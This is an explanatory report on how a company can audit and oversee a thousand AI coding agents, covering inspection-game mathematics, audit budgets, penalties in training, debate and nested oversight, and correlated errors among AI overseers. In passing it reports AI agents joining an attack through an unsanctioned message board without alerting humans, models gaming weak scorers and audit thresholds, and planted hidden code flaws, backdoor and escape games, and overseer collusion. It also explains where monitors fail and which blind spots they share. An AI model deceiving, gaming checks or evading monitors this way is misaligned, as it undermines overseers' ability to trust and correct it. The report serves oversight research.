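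Raising the penalty reduces how often the company audits but not how often the agents skip tests. If L goes from 9 to 49, the audit rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent, but the agents still skip 5 per cent of the tests. With L = 9, the company spends 50 hours on audits and loses 450 hours to the 45 violations it misses. With L = 49, it spends 10 hours on audits and loses 490 to the 49 it misses, so the total is still 500 hours. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this argument to Tsebelis, who applied inspection games to crime. In their own version, a larger fine reduces violations because the inspector keeps the fine and so has more reason to inspect. An inspector of AI agents collects nothing when an agent loses points, so Tsebelis's version seems closer to the company's position.

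Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. In their model, one AI system solves problems and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. Stronger penalties deter the solver from giving wrong answers, but the auditor then finds fewer errors and has less reason to check.

### What the inspector gains by going first

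The company can avoid this result by announcing its audit rate in advance and keeping to it, without revealing which changes it will check. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. If the company commits to auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of changes, an agent that compares its options will run every test. The company then loses nothing to violations, and its total loss falls from 500 hours to the roughly 50 hours it spends on audits. A higher penalty now helps too, because with L = 49 the audits take only about 10 hours.

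The commitment has to be credible. When every agent complies, every audit finds no violations, and five overworked inspectors will be tempted to omit a few. If the agents learn that the real audit rate is 5 per cent, they again gain by skipping the test. A program that selects the audits at random and records whether the inspectors did them would make the commitment easier to keep.

Agents can also learn from the audits they see. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, while the other side can count them. Suppose the company can audit an agent on only one day of a five-day week, an audit catches a violation only if it happens that day, and the penalty is still nine times the gain. By his formula, the inspector should audit on Monday with probability 1/14. If she hasn't used the audit yet,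 she should use it on Tuesday with probability 1/13, Wednesday with 1/12 and Thursday with 1/11. Otherwise she keeps it for Friday, which happens in 10 weeks out of 14.

If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the agent complies until the audit happens, then can do what it likes for the rest of the week. The audit is most useful before it happens, so the inspector often holds it back until Friday. The company can avoid this problem by scheduling each audit at random, independently of the others, so that an audit on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday less likely. The workload will then vary from week to week, so the inspectors need spare capacity for the busier weeks.

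### When the agents affect one another

If the agents don't affect one another, the company can apply the same calculation to each. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) cites earlier work showing that adding or removing some independent inspectees doesn't change the best strategy for the others. Coding agents may not be independent, because they compete for the same inspectors' time and can copy one another's methods.

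When agents copy each other, a small change in the audit rate can cause a large change in behaviour. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a population whose members switch to whatever seems to be working for others, without calculating anything. Suppose a violator gains g = 1 if undetected and loses L = 9 if caught. At an audit rate of 8 per cent, a violator gains 0.2 on average, so violations spread. At 12 per cent, a violator loses 0.2 on average, and violations die out. If an inspector cuts audits from 12 to 8 per cent, violations may not noticeably increase in the first week but may increase a great deal later.

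Kolokoltsov and Yang model inspectees who each respond to how common violations are in the whole population. Working out what thousands of interacting inspectees will do is very hard, so they solve the game for an infinite population instead. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of inspectees, so it should be about ten times smaller for 10,000 agents than for 1,000. The approximation assumes that inspectees in the same position behave alike and that everyone knows how common violations are. The inspector in their model inspects more as violations increase, until she runs out of resources. After that, each inspectee's risk of detection stops rising, even if violations keep increasing.

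If an organisation can do only a fixed number of audits, each new false claim lowers the risk of an audit for the others who make the same claim, so lying becomes less risky as it becomes more common. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how many audits the organisation needs to prevent this. The paper considers people who may misstate their circumstances to claim benefits or loans, but the same mathematics applies to agents that report on their own work. Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents rates its work as ordinary or excellent. It gets 1 unit of computing time for an ordinary rating and 2 for an excellent one, and a penalty of 10 if an audit shows that it lied. The company knows that about 200 agents really do excellent work, and it can do 60 audits.

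If only one agent lies, the company can spread its 60 audits over 201 claims of excellence. The liar faces a 30 per cent risk of an audit and can expect 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, which is worse than the 1 it would get for honesty. But if all 1,000 agents claim excellence, the risk falls to 6 per cent, and each can expect 2 − 0.06 × 10 = 1.4. Lying now pays because everyone else is lying. Das and colleagues assume that the agents will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the organisation. The budget is too small to rule out universal lying if it is no larger than

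number of agents × (top reward − next reward) / penalty = 1,000 × (2 − 1) / 10 = 100 audits

With more than 100 audits, the company can announce that it will use all of them on claims of excellence whenever it sees more such claims than it expects. An agent then gains nothing by lying, even if all the others lie. When all the agents are honest, slightly more than 20 audits of the 200 excellent claims are enough to keep them honest. The company therefore needs the capacity for over 100 audits but may use only a fifth of it. If it cut the 80 unused audits, it would bring back the bad equilibrium.

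Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the organisation worse off. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the organisation in their model commits to its audits in advance. Their results assume that audits reliably expose lies, and this budget rule also requires knowing what share of the work is really excellent. A company can estimate that share from a random sample, but reliably exposing lies is harder when the work is too difficult for its inspectors to judge.

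### Agents that report unsafe work

Other agents often see a violation long before an inspector does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have. About 700 joined the attack, and some declined. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) recounts that METR found no agent that tried to alert a human in the transcripts it reviewed. Any of those agents could have exposed the plan earlier than the outside monitoring did.

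Casheekar and Tangirala ask whether audits can teach agents to report unsafe work. In their game, a team earns a reward for every task it completes, even an unsafe one. Several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that did not report unsafe work.

Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1 to the team, and each silent agent has an expected fine of 0.375. If all four stay silent, the team gets 1 − 4 × 0.375 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets if all four report. But if only one switches from silence to reporting, the team loses the whole reward of 1 and saves just 0.375 in fines. Training usually changes behaviour in small steps, and from complete silence each small step towards reporting lowers the team's total. When the four agents share one policy (the learned rule that determines their actions)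 but choose independently, training leads back to silence if they start out silent more than about 72 per cent of the time. For small steps away from complete silence to raise the team's total, the expected fines must add up to more than 4, four times the amount that makes reporting the best policy.

If the witnesses learn separately, the auditor can concentrate on one of them. An expected fine of slightly more than 1 makes that agent report regardless of what the others do. Its report stops the task, so the other three gain nothing by staying silent, and a small fine is enough to change their behaviour too. Alternatively, the auditor can fine silent agents only when the unsafe task goes ahead. In an example with two witnesses, this removed the trap without increasing the total fine.

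The researchers tested the theory with small neural networks that controlled 64 agents and 128 tasks in each game. They first trained the agents to stay silent and then introduced audits. When agents that witnessed the same task learned in separate groups, 51.2 per cent of unsafe tasks still went ahead, compared with 84.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled the groups. But only 9 of 48 runs reduced unsafe tasks to below 1 per cent while completing at least 90 per cent of the legitimate ones. With twice the audit budget and audits designed for each grouping, the difference between groupings fell to about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

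A second experiment kept the groups fixed and compared ways of distributing the same audit budget. One method, a natural choice for preventing collusion, was "coalition audits". A coalition is a set of agents that stay silent together while the others report, and these audits maximise the fines that any coalition can expect relative to what it gains. They made silence unprofitable for every coalition, but this was not enough to teach silent agents to report, and 99.6 per cent of unsafe tasks still went ahead. Audits that aimed to get one group reporting first, then the next, reduced this to 57.4 per cent.

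The agents in this game were simple networks making a single choice, not language models, and the auditor could always tell whether an agent had kept quiet about unsafe work. Real agents may also coordinate. When the agents in the game shared one decision, so that all of them reported or all stayed silent, all 48 runs succeeded. Sharing a decision also changed how the networks explored during training, which may explain part of the result.

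### What can be a penalty for an AI agent?

These calculations all assume that L matters to the agent. A person who pays a fine has less money afterwards and remembers why, but a coding agent has no savings to lose, and it may finish its session within the hour and keep no memory of it.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes four conditions for an agent's incentives. The company must be able to set the incentive, and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding what to do. The incentive must also depend on verified results rather than the agent's own account, and it must change what the agent can do or what it receives. A threat in the instructions of a fine that would never be imposed doesn't meet these conditions. A larger computing budget earned through clean audits could meet them, if the agent's choices depend on the budget.

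Training provides the clearest case of a penalty. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score and less likely if it earns a low one. An audit during training can lower the score, and this works even if the agent doesn't fear the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only in this sense.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested such audits on a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A basic automated scorer rated the model's answers during training, and the model learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, for example by inventing confident details about companies and laws that didn't exist. In an audit, a better scorer replaced the first score with its own and subtracted a fine if the first score had been much too high. The researchers varied the audit rate and the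 fine but kept their product constant, so simple deterrence theory predicts that all the combinations would work equally well.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model's answers to its earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties helped, while rare audits with large penalties barely did. The paper attributes part of the difference to training, where a few enormous penalties dominate the updates and make learning erratic. A company that replaces 100 audits and a penalty of 9 with 20 audits and a penalty of 49 may therefore teach a model much less, even though the two policies look almost equivalent in theory. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the judges rated the quality of answers rather than whether the model broke rules.

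The same experiment compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked any answer that the cheap scorer rated much higher than a second scorer did. Targeted audits gave the best result, 73.1 per cent, but they checked 8.2 per cent of answers instead of the planned 5, and each audit achieved about as much as a random one. There was also weak evidence that the model had begun to keep its answers just below the level that triggered an audit, which it could not do with random audits.

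Some audits are more useful than others. One common training method has the model make several attempts at a problem and rewards each attempt for beating the group's average. If one attempt in eight passes a weak test, it scores 0.875 above the average, but if seven pass, each scores only 0.125 above it. Cheating is therefore rewarded most when few attempts pass, and checking every pass in such a group takes little work. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to use this principle to allocate a limited number of resource-intensive checks.

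In their own training experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, for a pair of systems that solved and checked programming problems. They found that fixed rewards don't reliably bring such a pair to a stable equilibrium, so they adjusted the rewards during training. This cut confident but wrong solutions by up to 52 per cent compared with their best alternatives. The result shows that rewards and penalties can shape both systems during training, but it is weaker evidence about whether a finished agent will change its behaviour when a company announces a new audit rate.

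For an audit rule to deter an agent, the agent has to work out the rule's consequences. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this by having language models choose how to report the factors behind an answer. Under one rule, the chance of an audit depended on what the model reported, so leaving factors out could have a higher expected payoff than honesty. Under the other, the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report, and honesty had the highest expected payoff. When the models were given the expected payoff of every option, they nearly always chose the option with the highest, honest or not. When they were given only the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. A company that wants deterrence may therefore have to spell out the payoffs, but a model that follows them so closely will also cheat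 whenever cheating has the higher payoff.

The same work calculated what a perfectly self-interested reporter would do in 600 artificial cases. Making 10 per cent of the audits independent of the report was enough to make honesty the best choice in 98.4 per cent of the cases. A company that targets most of its audits by risk could keep a small random share to encourage honest reporting.

Other experiments give more reason to doubt that language models respond to penalties as the theory requires. Su ran two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive wording in the instructions had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. This is only indirect evidence about deterrence, because a model already performing as well as it can might not improve but could still cheat less. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played repeated games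 in which they were supposed to keep their penalties low. Their behaviour changed when the instructions were in a different language and when all the penalties were ten times smaller, although neither change should affect the best choice. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, apparently misinterpreted the scale in Vietnamese and played to maximise its penalties. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

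Newer models can still react differently from people. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) put models in the role of financial auditors and applied four kinds of pressure. Under three of them, including an inducement, the models showed the opposite of the classic human pattern, and GPT-6 models and Claude Opus only ever became more cautious. The comparison is rough because the human studies used different tests. Still, a company can't be sure that a deterrent will move agents in the same direction as people, so it can't rely on research on taxpayers to estimate the size of the effect.

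Catching a violation is still useful when the agent doesn't care about the penalty. The company can withdraw that agent's permissions, correct its instructions and look for the same behaviour in other agents that run on the same model. But it then has to rely on detection rather than deterrence. 100 audits would deter 1,000 agents that weigh the penalty, but if one agent breaks the rules regardless, those audits have only a one in ten chance of including its work.

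## Can AI systems do the inspecting on people's behalf?

An AI overseer can read the work of all 1,000 agents, so the company would no longer rely on luck to check the work of a lone rule-breaker. But the company would have to trust the overseer's judgement, including on work that its human inspectors can't judge well themselves.

### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

Much of the research on this problem goes back to three proposals from 2018. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Suppose that a coding agent has rewritten the company's encryption. One debater argues that the new version is safe. The other argues that it has a weakness and has to point to where it is in the code, and the first has to respond. After a few rounds, they may be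 disagreeing only about whether the program ever uses the same random number twice. An inspector who could not have found the weakness alone may be able to check that. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

Iterated amplification, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, divides a hard question into smaller ones instead. An inspector who has to decide whether a very large change is safe might split the decision into 20 smaller questions, give each to a copy of an AI assistant and combine the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. With 20 copies of the new assistant, the inspector can take on a larger question, and the process repeats.

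Recursive reward modelling, by Jan Leike and colleagues, uses AI helpers to produce better training rewards. A reward model is an AI system that learns from people's judgements how to score an agent's work. People first train agents on tasks they can judge alone, such as summarising a code change. Those agents then help people judge a harder task, and the resulting judgements train the reward model for the next agent.

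*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and recombine. Some faults, however, come from how the parts of a system work together. For example, one part of a program may accept any text from a user, while another runs whatever text it receives. Each is acceptable if the other checks the text, so AI assistants that see only one part each may all report that theirs is fine. Mistakes can also spread, because each round builds on the results of the last.

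*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested debate with many pairs of language models. Two debaters argued for three rounds in front of a judge that couldn't see the source material. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth the judge's ability made little difference. The tests assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. A false answer may also sometimes be easier to argue for than a true one.

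Having several models debate an answer doesn't always improve it either. In the medical safety tests in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), debate raised a model's score on one test from 48.5 to 60.6 but lowered it on another from 90.8 to 86.0.

### A chain of trusted overseers

If an agent is far more capable than its overseer, the company could put other models between them. People check a modest model until they trust it, that model checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this "nested scalable oversight" and try to calculate how often it would work.

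They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the system under oversight is rated D points above its overseer, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 per cent of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Each model has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other models on the website Chatbot Arena. It also has two ratings in each of four games, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. The researchers fitted lines for how the game ratings rise with the general rating. They used these lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system's general rating were 400 points above that of the first trusted overseer, with the best number of steps in between.

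| Game | What the overseer has to do | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. The result for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, because it comes from the fitted lines. In the games the researchers ran, even the strongest adversaries won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger adversaries did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, and those working flaws were no harder to notice than the ones from weaker adversaries.

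Adding steps to the chain narrows the ability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest agent is 800 general points above the first trusted overseer, and each general point is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point lead over an adversary of equal general ability. If the first overseer checks the agent directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If it instead checks a model halfway between them, and that model checks the agent, both checks are evenly matched. Each succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25 per cent of the time.

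| Checks in the chain | Success if the overseer leads by 400 points at equal ability | Success if neither leads at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 9% | almost 0 |

In the first case, four checks are best. Beyond four, each check becomes only slightly more reliable, and the extra chances to fail outweigh that gain. In the second case, even a tiny gap leaves each check little better than a coin toss, so a single check is best. A company therefore has to find a form of oversight that favours the overseer before it adds steps. In three of the four games, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range, but a single step was better against the strongest adversaries.

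The chain also has to work for each new generation of models. If it has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time and the company introduces a new model every six months, the chance that it has never failed falls below half after three and a half years.

These calculations treat the steps as independent, so they would be too optimistic if one corrupted overseer helped the next agent evade oversight. The games are also much simpler than real work, and the adversaries were ordinary models that the researchers had told to deceive. The method, which a company could apply to its own agents and overseers, seems more useful than the ranking of the games.

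### A limit on harm with several weaker overseers

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, lets the company use the strong agent without trusting it. A panel of weaker overseers restricts what the agent does, and the restriction tightens whenever harm gets through.

For each decision, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them has to be a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. Every overseer scores every action, and the penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's:

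penalty = |overseer 1's score for the action − its score for the baseline| + the same for overseer 2, and so on

Suppose that an agent proposes three fixes for a fault, and three overseers rate how suspicious each looks from 0 to 1.

| Fix | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (the baseline) | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 | 1.2 |

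The system chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ (lambda) is the level of caution. At λ = 0, it ignores the overseers and chooses the thorough fix. At λ = 0.5, the three fixes score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so it chooses the medium one. At λ = 2, it chooses the minimal one. The overseers don't have to agree on what a good fix looks like, but even an action they consider safer than the baseline gets a penalty, because any difference counts.

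People set a target for the share of harmful actions, say 5 per cent, and the system adjusts λ after each action:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 is harmful, λ keeps rising until the agent has to choose safer actions.

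Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the share of harmful actions after N decisions:

harmful share ≤ target + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / step size + 1) / N

Here λ_safe is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ_safe is 2 and λ starts at 0, the limit is about 7.6 per cent after 300 decisions and 5.3 per cent after 3,000. The limit holds whatever order the cases come in, even if an adversary chooses them.

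The proof assumes that the baseline is never harmful, that every other action gets at least some penalty, and that the system finds out after each action whether it did harm. The last assumption is hard for the company to meet, because its inspectors can review so few of its 50,000 weekly changes. It could wait for faults to show up in use, since the proof allows for delays, but a delay of up to D decisions adds D/N to the limit. If faults take up to 30 days to appear, D is about 214,000, and the company needs more than 21 million decisions, or about eight years, before the delay adds less than one percentage point. The actual rate may be much lower than this worst-case limit, but the guarantee would be of little use in the first few years.

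A limit on the average also does little to limit the harm from the worst single action. At 5 per cent, the company would still accept up to 2,500 harmful changes a week, and one of them might delete its customer database. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany checks on individual actions.

The guarantee holds even if the overseers are poor. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the baseline, λ rises until the agent does little except the baseline, which still meets the target. Judging the overseers therefore requires measuring how much useful work the agent can still do.

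The main experiment used 300 real software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each fault, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough fix. For about half the faults, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each fix in ten separate calls, each of which included only four other files from the project.

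| Policy | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but at the 5 per cent target it solved only slightly more faults than the minimal fixes did. Nearly half of the thorough fixes had no planted flaw, so overseers that could reliably recognise these fixes would have let through far more useful work.

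Caution reduced performance less in a text adventure game where players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Without restrictions, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. Honest play often earns as much as dishonest play in this game, which may not be true of many real tasks.

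### Live supervision and its false alarms

An overseer watching an agent work has to recognise a mistake before the agent acts on it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the overseer could let it go ahead or replace it with another. The overseer could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

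Because the shop was a simulation, the researchers could restore it to the moment before an intervention and let the agent continue five times with the overseer's action and five times with the agent's own. An agent sometimes recovers without help, so the difference in success rates shows how much the intervention helped. The overseers watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

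| Overseer | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 |

Every overseer intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but even the best interventions raised the success rate by less than half. Recognising that a run needed help was apparently easier than choosing the right moment and the right action. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it saw a complete run and knew that it had failed, but only 30.6 when it watched live. It often intervened early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1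 Sol. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model that writes good incident reports will also prevent incidents.

The false alarms did almost no damage here because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but they would matter more if an inspector had to check each one. About 71 per cent of the runs in the experiment were heading for failure. That rate is plausible for difficult tasks, but dangerous acts would be far rarer. If 10 runs in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would flag nine or ten of them and about 79 harmless ones. At half an hour per check, the false alarms alone would take about 40 of the company's 200 inspector hours. Rates based on 25 runs are also very uncertain. In addition, all the failures were honest mistakes, which an agent doesn't try to hide.

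Adding a second layer of overseers can filter out some false alarms before they reach a person. Kim and colleagues built an oversight system for healthcare with up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists. A router assigns AI overseers with different medical roles to the tiers. Each overseer rates the risk, gives its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to escalate the case. The case moves up if any overseer in a tier recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it as a group, unless the tier above sends it back. A final AI system then combines all the opinions into one assessment.

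Suppose a tier has four overseers and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, 18.5 per cent of harmless cases are flagged by at least one of them. If the next tier sends three-quarters of those back, fewer than 5 per cent of all harmless cases go further. But the next tier may send back some dangerous cases too.

The tiered system beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. In judging how urgently patients needed care, it scored 62.0 per cent with one model, compared with 57.1 per cent for the next-best methods. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most, and putting more capable models in the lower tiers improved it. This makes sense because later tiers can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach them.

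The system often asked for a human because its overseers were highly confident that the risk was serious. A rule that escalates only when an overseer is unsure would miss these cases. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on urgency decisions from 40 to 60 per cent, so the AI tiers were far from replacing the clinicians. The benchmark scores don't show how many harmless cases hospital staff would have to review.

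### When overseers miss the same things

The value of several overseers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three overseers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and one alarm is enough to catch a fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Suppose a company has three AI inspectors check every change, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault 0.1 per cent of the time. With 500 faulty changes a week, the company would miss one fault every two weeks on average. If the inspectors share exactly the same blind spots, the second and third add nothing, and the company would miss 50 faults a week.

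Even partly shared blind spots remove most of the benefit of using several overseers. If half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot they all share and the rest are independent, about 5 per cent of faults still get past all three, and a hundred overseers with the same blind spot would miss about as many.

Many studies have found that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies.

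When two accurate models agree, it may only mean that both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they are right or wrong together on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also compares the probabilities the models give each answer, and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

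Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy explained only part of this. An AI overseer from another company may therefore still favour the agents it checks. Stronger models trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two had made different mistakes at the start.

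Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If two overseers that each miss 10 per cent of faults had this correlation, they would both miss

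0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

instead of 1 per cent.

A common way to express the loss is to ask how many independent overseers would provide as much information as the real ones:

effective number = number of overseers / (1 + (number of overseers − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured an average correlation of 0.39 among them. The nine were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Some of these questions are ambiguous,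 and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

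Buying overseers from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models. Weaker open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) shared far fewer errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models were wrong more often, and a vote of all 11 models was less accurate (91.5 per cent) than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3 per cent).

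Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. The company's random audits could supply these examples, but if they find about four faults a week, collecting 100 would take about six months. The inspectors could collect examples faster by planting known faults and recording which overseers miss them, though planted faults may differ from real ones. They would also have to plant faults that people find hard to spot, or the test might miss a blind spot that people and AI overseers share.

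Most of these measurements come from questions with known answers, and overseers may share more or fewer mistakes when they watch agents at work. Until a company has measured how often its own overseers make the same mistakes, it would be safer to treat three approvals as only slightly better evidence than one.

### Harm that no single agent causes

All these methods mainly judge one answer, one action or one agent's run. An agent's work may look harmless by itself but cause harm when combined with the work of others. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 agents may send a shared database 50 requests a minute, and the database fails at 20,000. If 500 agents use half their allowance, the database receives 12,500 requests and keeps working. If those 500 use their full allowance, it receives 25,000 and fails, but an overseer that checks each agent against its limit finds nothing wrong.

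Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that a system of safe models can still be unsafe, because agents use one another's outputs and can amplify small errors. They also warn that AI overseers may share the biases of the agents they monitor and come to rely on one another's judgements. The paper reports no experiments, but the findings on shared mistakes support this second concern.

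They suggest measuring the group directly, for example by recording how long an error takes to reach half the agents, or what share of agents adopts a risky behaviour. An AI overseer could calculate such figures from the agents' messages and logs. In the database example, it would need to monitor the total number of requests, and someone would have to know that this total matters and what the limit is. After an alarm, stopping a single agent wouldn't help much, since none has broken a rule. The company would have to lower the allowance for all of them or make them take turns.

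## What do people have to specify, and in what form?

The company can cut the database allowance of all 1,000 agents with one decision, before any of them acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the term "anticipatory oversight" for setting the terms before an agent starts. They argue that people need this as well as the ability to react. Stepping in on every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent useful, while people who look only at overall patterns often find harm too late.

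One example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom she is supposed to supervise as part of her job. She might have approved each refusal. To prevent the pattern, she would have had to tell the agent beforehand that supervision matters.

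### What has to be settled before the agents start

Besides the objective, the constraints and the range of each setting, people have to decide who may change these later, because a limit does little if the agents or the search can move it. The company might settle on the following:

| What people specify | Example | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Number of changes still in use without a fault after 30 days | Managers |
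| Constraints | No agent touches customer data; inspection takes at most 200 hours a week | Managers, with the consent of whoever answers to customers |
| Settings and their ranges | Random audits of 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of changes | Managers set the range; the search chooses within it |
| Escalation triggers | Any attempt to reach customer data goes to an inspector | Inspectors |
| Records | Fault counts, logs and the random choice of audits | Neither the search nor the agents |

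The last row is easy to forget. If the search could change how the company counts faults, it could improve its score by counting fewer of them.

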